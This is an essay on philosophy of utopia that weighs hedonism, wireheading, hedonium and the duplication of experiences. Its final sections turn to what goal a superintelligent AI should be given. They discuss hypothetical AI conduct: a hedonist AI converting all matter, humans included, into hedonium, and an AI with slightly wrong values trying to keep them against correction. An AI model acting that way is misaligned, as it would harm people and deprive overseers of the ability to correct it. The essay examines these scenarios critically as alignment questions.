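People who also want excitement and the possibility of failure could play games, which for Bostrom include climbing Everest. A utopian could ask a machine for instant transport to the summit, just as climbers today could take a helicopter. Today's climbers don't think this makes the climb pointless, because they have chosen to do it on foot. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), where he warns that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it.

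Bostrom proposes a way for someone to make a difference to others. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and edits their own brain if necessary to keep the pledge. The climber can then save that person from sadness, and the person who pledged does good by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" and thinks playing in a World Cup your community cares about would be more natural.

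For the strictest people, who want a purpose that nobody invented for their benefit, Bostrom suggests ritual, because a robot can't go to church for you at Easter or fast for you on Yom Kippur. Atheists could honor a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, since nobody else can fulfill that wish. Alexander doubts that anyone in this future could make a unique, interesting contribution to the lives of many living people, though he points out that most of us don't do that now.

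Alexander also worries that sport and religion wouldn't survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could tell from your genes and your training plan exactly how much you'd lift in two years, the winner would be whoever followed the plan most faithfully, and a favorite might lose because they missed training to attend a funeral. With robot bodies, the richest player would buy the best one. A being with an IQ of one billion might also work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, prayer loses its point, and if one is, going to church becomes a routine obligation, like doing your taxes.

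The worry about sport is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky says a race needs a real chance of winning or losing, but by this he means that nobody has arranged for you to win, not that the outcome is physically undetermined. A lifter must still lift the weight even if a computer has predicted the result, and the lost suspense mainly affects the spectators. The worry about religion is more serious, though it doesn't affect the example of the grandmother, because her wish doesn't depend on whether God exists. Still, if remembering their grandmothers is the most serious thing omnipotent beings do, their future isn't obviously better than that of the lotus gods.

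### Leaving utopia for a while

The only sentences of *Deep Utopia* that Alexander liked without reservation are a few passing references to "utopia-free zones", where no machine will rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse. He takes the idea much further than Bostrom. Visitors could agree on a safe word in advance, and utopians could argue about whether to allow zones without one, which would give them some politics. People who regretted learning the truth about God could have a machine erase the knowledge and lower their IQs to 100 so that they couldn't work it out again. Others could do heavy farm labor in the utopian equivalent of Amish country and go hungry if the corn didn't grow. Or they could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of being posthuman.

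Most of this develops the self-imposed limits of the 2014 essay, where posthumans had to forget their powers so they wouldn't use them at the first injury. A zone with no rescue and no safe word solves that problem without amnesia. Alexander also no longer treats bliss and games as alternatives for different people. In the review he wonders whether bliss might be more fun after "a grueling stint in 18th-century France", and whether moving between levels of utopia would make a richer life than staying at one. The lives don't need to be ordinary human ones any more either, since a designer could cut the dull parts of Napoleon's or have him invade Cancun instead of Russia.

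Alexander calls the device that would do this an experience machine, which brings back Nozick's objections. Someone living as Napoleon makes real decisions and struggles with them, so he does more than feel active. But Napoleon's decisions matter because of the people they affect. If the other people in the simulation are unconscious, his decisions affect no one, but if they are conscious, utopia once again contains starving peasants and smallpox. A designer could fill the other roles with willing posthumans, but few would volunteer for the ones that involve so much suffering.

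Alexander wishes Bostrom had set one of the book's short stories in utopia, to test whether outsiders would find its inhabitants' lives happy and meaningful. He isn't sure he could write one himself. Such a story may be hard to write mainly because fiction needs trouble, which people may not need in their lives.

### Would activity matter to someone who didn't miss it?

All these schemes are for people who still want something to do. Alexander's posthumans could instead remove that desire. If activity is valuable only because beings like us get bored without it, then lotus gods who can't get bored lack nothing and don't need challenges like climbing Everest.

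Anyone who rejects the lotus gods' future has to say that activity is good even for a being that doesn't miss it. A contributor to *Against Against Boredom* argues that eliminating boredom would be wrong because it would improve our feelings but not our well-being. But a hedonist won't accept that our feelings can improve without our well-being improving too, and anyone else will want to know what well-being includes besides feelings.

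Yudkowsky accepts that our kind of boredom is an accident of evolution. A different kind of mind might explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing it had found. He doesn't think this should make us value novelty any less, because we have only our own values to judge the future by. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks values must be universal to matter, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who found the lotus gods acceptable and whose values are as human as Yudkowsky's.

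Yudkowsky's example of Peer, who makes table legs, suggests that activity isn't quite what he wants to defend. Peer is busy all day and never bored, yet Yudkowsky says Peer might as well be a limbless blob having fantastic orgasms. Yudkowsky objects that Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th table leg that he didn't learn from the others. Many people would choose a motionless life of understanding the entire universe over Peer's workshop.

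So perhaps the lotus gods lack growth because they have finished growing. Bostrom jokes that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Babies learn faster than adults, but few of us conclude that adults are worse off, because adults have the benefit of what they learned. The lotus gods have the benefit of everything anyone ever learned. Yudkowsky's advice to value whole histories still supports an objection to their future. If the sitting never ends, it will make up almost all of their history, despite the ages of effort that led to the throne.

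## The case that both futures are good, and what it would ask of an AI

A hedonist would hope that the sitting never ends, because on their view only pleasure matters, not whether a being has finished growing or ever grew at all. If the two futures contain the same bliss and no suffering, then on this view they are equally good, and Alexander should not have despised the wireheads.

### Where the contempt comes from

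The hedonist still has to explain why we feel contempt for wireheads. A drug addict lying in a squalid room is probably ill and short of money, and may have children who need them. The drug will also become less effective. It makes sense to recoil from this, but Alexander's wireheads have no neglected children, and their drug never loses its effect. On the hedonist's account, we are recoiling from harms of real addiction that the wirehead future doesn't contain.

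Gómez-Emilsson (2016), of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, adds a social explanation in *Wireheading Done Right*. He suspects that hedonism has low status partly because arguing against it makes people look sophisticated. This may be true of some philosophers, but it is less likely to explain why so few of Kelly Inglis's survey respondents wanted a world of pure pleasure, since they had few people to impress.

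If associations discredit our contempt for one future, they also discredit our approval of the other. We associate lotus thrones with wisdom and holiness, just as we associate dingy rooms with overdose. Discounting both reactions would leave us with no verdict on either future, so the hedonist also needs a positive reason to think that bliss is enough.

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, calls pleasure "the engine of meaning" on his website, HedWeb, and thinks that nothing would matter without pleasant or unpleasant feeling. That is plausible, but it only makes feeling necessary for value, not sufficient. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, includes a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In that model a future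 without happiness is worth nothing, as Pearce thinks, but so is a happy future without autonomy.

### Bliss with some variety in it

Pearce doesn't want humanity to become wireheads. In HedWeb's *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, he suggests that posthumans who revive the frozen dead might redesign their brains for "intelligent bliss", and in HedWeb's *JANUARY* (2026) he still calls for "life based on gradients of bliss". He means that everyone would always feel wonderful, but more so at some times than at others, and the dips would warn people of harm as pain does now. A wirehead whose bliss never varies can't learn anything from how it feels, but someone with these gradients who touched a hot stove would feel merely good instead of ecstatic, and would take their hand away.

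Gómez-Emilsson also wants the bliss to vary, but from one kind to another. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which people get from stimulants or exercise, from slow euphoria, which they get from opioids or a hug, and from spiritual euphoria, which concerns "the big picture". Drugs are a poor way to pursue any of them because the brain counteracts their effects, which weaken with each use and are followed by withdrawal. But removing that feedback risks leaving people stuck, the way someone on a methamphetamine binge may repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours.

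His solution is to rewire the brain so that each euphoria briefly dulls itself and makes the next one easier to reach. He imagines a couple, Link and Leona, who wake up full of zest and work hard, spend the afternoon in strange creative states, and relax at night into something like a healthy version of heroin. They never crave the state they have just left, and they keep learning. (Nobody knows how to do this. Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars.)

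These are much more attractive lives than those in the dingy rooms, but the reasons for preferring them are mostly practical. Pearce's gradients are useful to beings who still have to avoid dangers such as hot stoves. Gómez-Emilsson's wireheads need to stay productive because he fears that "pure replicators", minds that care only about surviving and multiplying, will otherwise crowd them out. Alexander's posthumans have neither problem, at least in the most benign version of their world. A strict hedonist there would see no reason to keep the dips in pleasure and would raise them all to the maximum. Anyone who would still rather be Link or Leona must value something besides pleasure, perhaps the learning.

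### Neither wireheads nor lotus gods

If only pleasure matters, hedonium would be better than either a room or a throne, because it is optimized for pleasure and nothing else. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word in his 24 March 2012 essay "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?", along with "dolorium", its equivalent for pain.

Shulman argues that optimized hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain from each joule. Simon Knutsson objects that even if this is true, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build. That matters to anyone who hopes to fill the universe with pleasure, because a civilization that can make hedonium can presumably make dolorium too.

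Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, says that an AI with hedonism as its final goal would run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps including memory, perception, planning and language. It might simulate these minds only coarsely, replace frequent calculations with a table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. The passage also seems to be in his book *Superintelligence*, from the same year.

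A hedonist could get far more bliss from the same computing power by leaving out the lotus gods' knowledge. Suppose a lotus god uses 99 units of computing power for its knowledge of the universe and one for its bliss. Those 100 units could instead run 100 minds that know nothing and feel just as good. Understanding the universe might deepen the god's joy, but it would have to make that joy a hundred times greater to match the total joy of the ignorant minds.

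An efficient builder wouldn't make Alexander's wireheads either, because they have a great deal of posthuman knowledge and power that they never use. So the hedonist who set out to defend both futures ends up believing that both waste most of their potential, though they are still better than an empty universe. Anyone drawn to hedonism because it supports keeping the lotus gods should notice that it also supports soon replacing them with something more efficient.

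Hedonists also have their own reason to worry about hedonium. Bostrom's AI takes every shortcut that is harmless according to *its* definition of pleasure. If that definition is slightly wrong, the AI might fill galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. A lotus god takes a lot of resources, but it at least resembles minds we know can enjoy themselves.

### Is a future the sum of its moments?

Most people will feel that a universe of identical blissful moments lacks something. Some advocates of hedonium reply that these people are confusing variety with quality. They compare ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach followed by five at a waterfall, where every second is equally enjoyable. Anyone who prefers the second trip is probably imagining that the change of scene adds excitement. But any such excitement is already included in how enjoyable each second is, so they are counting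 it twice.

The advocates then compare an ordinary, fairly happy American life with a life of the same length spent in a chair, staring at a blank wall, in the greatest possible bliss at every instant. They think we should prefer the life in the chair once we stop counting variety twice.

They are right about the double-counting, and it probably affects how people react to Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that replays its best experience forever. It's hard to imagine watching anything that many times without imagining being sick of it. But correcting the mistake may not remove the whole preference, because someone can accept that the person in the chair is never bored and still think a life with friends and discoveries is better.

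To rule this out, the advocates argue that a complete account of everyone's experiences would be a complete account of reality, so whatever makes one future better than another must be in those experiences. They infer that the value of a future is the sum of the values of its moments, with nothing added for how the moments fit together.

That last step fails. A list of everyone's income in a country determines how unequal the country is, even though inequality isn't anyone's income or the sum of them. Likewise, a full list of experiences determines whether they are all alike and whether they get better or worse over time. These are relations between experiences, and someone who cares about them doesn't need any fact missing from the list. The value of a future might still be a sum, but this argument doesn't show that it is. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has already rejected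 the premise, since they care whether an experience is connected to something outside it.

### Does a second copy count?

Alexander's comic story "Answer to Job", as it appears in Slate Star Codex Abridged, raises a stranger problem for hedonium. Job asks why God, who had already made one perfectly happy universe, didn't make this one perfectly happy too. God replies that on a computational theory of identity, where a person is the computation that their mind carries out, two people who experience nothing but bliss "are just one person", so a second perfect universe would add nobody. Job suggests changing a small detail, such as making the sun a cube. God has already done that, and has created every other possible variation on the perfect universe. He then moved on to universes with a little evil, and eventually to Job's, which has an immense amount of evil but more happiness than suffering.

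If God in the story is right, a galaxy of identical hedonium contains only one happy mind, and the rest of the hedonium adds nothing. The same may be true of the lotus gods. They all know everything and respond to it with the same equanimity and joy, so a billion of them might count as one person.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the opposite view. On this view, which he calls Duplication, two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences. On the rival view, Unification, there is only one. He points out that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, and it seems absurd that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of their brain state exists elsewhere.

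The absurdity gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did, so if Unification were true, nobody could add any pain or pleasure to the world.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some unlucky observers will measure 3.1. Normally this doesn't matter, because far more observers get the right answer and we are probably among them. But if identical experiences count only once, repeats of the correct readings add nothing, and mistaken readings become just as common as correct ones.

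These are good arguments for counting two experiences instead of one, but they don't establish that the second blissful experience is worth as much as the first. Someone who values variety can agree with Bostrom about the number of experiences and still think the billionth copy adds very little. MacAskill lists this among the ways a future could go wrong without anyone in it noticing, because if diversity matters, a future of identical, perfectly optimized lives could lose almost all its value.

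Unification wouldn't be much of an obstacle to hedonium anyway, because a builder could give each mind a slightly different experience, much as Job proposed with the sun. A hundred details with two options each would distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ minds, which is more than 10³⁰.

Duplication also has an odd consequence. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, then splits every wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. He concludes that one mind becomes two, because the two halves of the computer could now run differently if something changed one of them. Since the strength of the current makes no difference in his model, a hedonist AI could double the happiness in a computer by splitting its wires, and could keep splitting them until they were as thin as physics allowed, though this seems too easy a way to improve the universe.

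### Sparing the Milky Way

Whether to give an AI a goal like this is a practical question for people who expect someone to build one far more capable than we are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers having the AI work out what is morally right and then do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, so the AI would convert everything within reach into hedonium. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die.

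*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström 2014) quotes a compromise that Bostrom suggests. The AI could set aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and whatever "beatific posthuman spirits" we might become, and still have a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. Bostrom would be inclined to choose this even if it were morally wrong. He thinks the choice is consistent with "placing great weight on morality" because it would give up only a small fraction of the total good.

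Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't see how Bostrom's position could be consistent. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so Bostrom is choosing only what happens in this one. He might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and that choice would be far worse than any immoral act in history. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. He admits, though, that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

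If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström is right, because on that view a mind's pleasure counts the same however many other happy minds exist. The compromise makes more sense for someone who isn't sure that hedonism is true. MacAskill estimates that we could reach 20 billion galaxies, so giving up the Milky Way would sacrifice one part in 20 billion of what a hedonist could hope for. Even someone with a one-in-a-million doubt about hedonism might think that a very small sacrifice to guard against being wrong. A convinced hedonist could reply that the sacrifice is still 10⁴⁵ happy minds, and there's no agreed way to weigh a loss on one moral theory against a gain on another.

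MacAskill describes nearly the same division of the universe, but as a trade. People with ordinary values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, get the other galaxies. Each side gets almost everything it wanted, and nobody has to act against their morality.

Trade works less well between groups that both want the whole universe. MacAskill suggests that hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which fairly describes lotus gods. But under the invented figures used earlier, if each side has 100 units of computing power and works alone, the hedonists can make 100 blissful minds and the others can make one all-knowing mind. If they pool their resources, they get two lotus gods. That doubles the number of all-knowing minds but cuts the number of blissful ones by 98%. With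 equal contributions, the deal could suit both sides only if bliss and knowledge needed similar amounts of computing power and could share some of their machinery. MacAskill doubts that such compromises would gain much when both sides value every extra galaxy as much as the last and have very particular ideas about how to use it.

### The shockwave

The dispute has also reached the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. A post there, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, proposes that people start working toward hedonium now. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* describes the "shockwave" as self-replicating probes that would spread at close to the speed of light, converting matter as they went, until the expansion of the universe put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

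The post argues that a converted universe would contain so much happiness that even a tiny increase in the chance of it would outweigh almost any other good work. Like Bostrom, the author would leave room for everyone else, converting only lifeless matter outside inhabited solar systems as a hedge in case existence has some meaning besides pleasure.

One commenter objected to the hedge. They wanted a lot of matter for art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and would not hand over 99.9999% of the universe to people who wanted only hedonium, though they were happy for hedonists to use their own share that way. The objection seems fair, because someone who thinks hedonium is worthless would see saving a few solar systems as almost no hedge at all.

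Another commenter thought that people working on the long-term future were already on course to create the shockwave "if and only if it's the right thing to do". On this view humanity should first make itself safe, then think for a long time before deciding. The delay would waste an enormous amount of potential happiness, but much less than a confident mistake. A third reply pointed out that even a convinced hedonist should work on human survival and better spaceflight for now, since nobody will be able to make hedonium for centuries. (The timescale came from the post itself. MacAskill thinks that with AI driving industrial growth, people could be settling other star systems within decades or even years, which would leave much less time to think.)

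### What we would want on reflection

People could ask an AI to do what humanity would want after knowing more and thinking longer, instead of telling it what is good. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition, and Bostrom takes it seriously as an option. It is attractive here because Alexander had two strong reactions that didn't fit together, and an AI that acted on either of them might have built a future he would soon have rejected.

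Advocates of hedonium can accept this approach, because they think everyone who reflected clearly would end up wanting it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that everyone would end up wanting the same thing. If there are no objective moral facts, people will start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give a simple theory that conflicts with a strong feeling. Even two hedonistic utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what size and type of mind produces them most efficiently. If they disagreed, each might regard the other's hedonium as nearly worthless. If there are objective moral facts, people might agree about them more easily, but they might find the truth so alien that they'd refuse to act on it.

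So reflection may not settle the matter, but the alternatives look worse. MacAskill writes that we have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. A civilization full of striving and friendship could be a tremendous waste of resources if only experience matters, but a universe of "happiness machines" could lose almost everything of value if other things matter too.

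He would aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society that can steer toward a very good future, whatever that turns out to be, without being the goal itself. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish side by side, and decide carefully about anything hard to reverse. The idea is still in development. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists an essay called "Viatopia" from January 2026, and *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited EA Forum readers to spend a week that April debating the series.

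MacAskill would like AI systems that are uncertain about morality and want to do whatever is good, instead of pursuing a fixed list of good things. He thinks this is easier to get right, because an AI that reasons about ethics slightly wrongly might correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. He wouldn't rely on this alone, and also wants AI that people can correct and control, partly to gain time. But he doubts that companies will build morally uncertain AI, because they want models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial.
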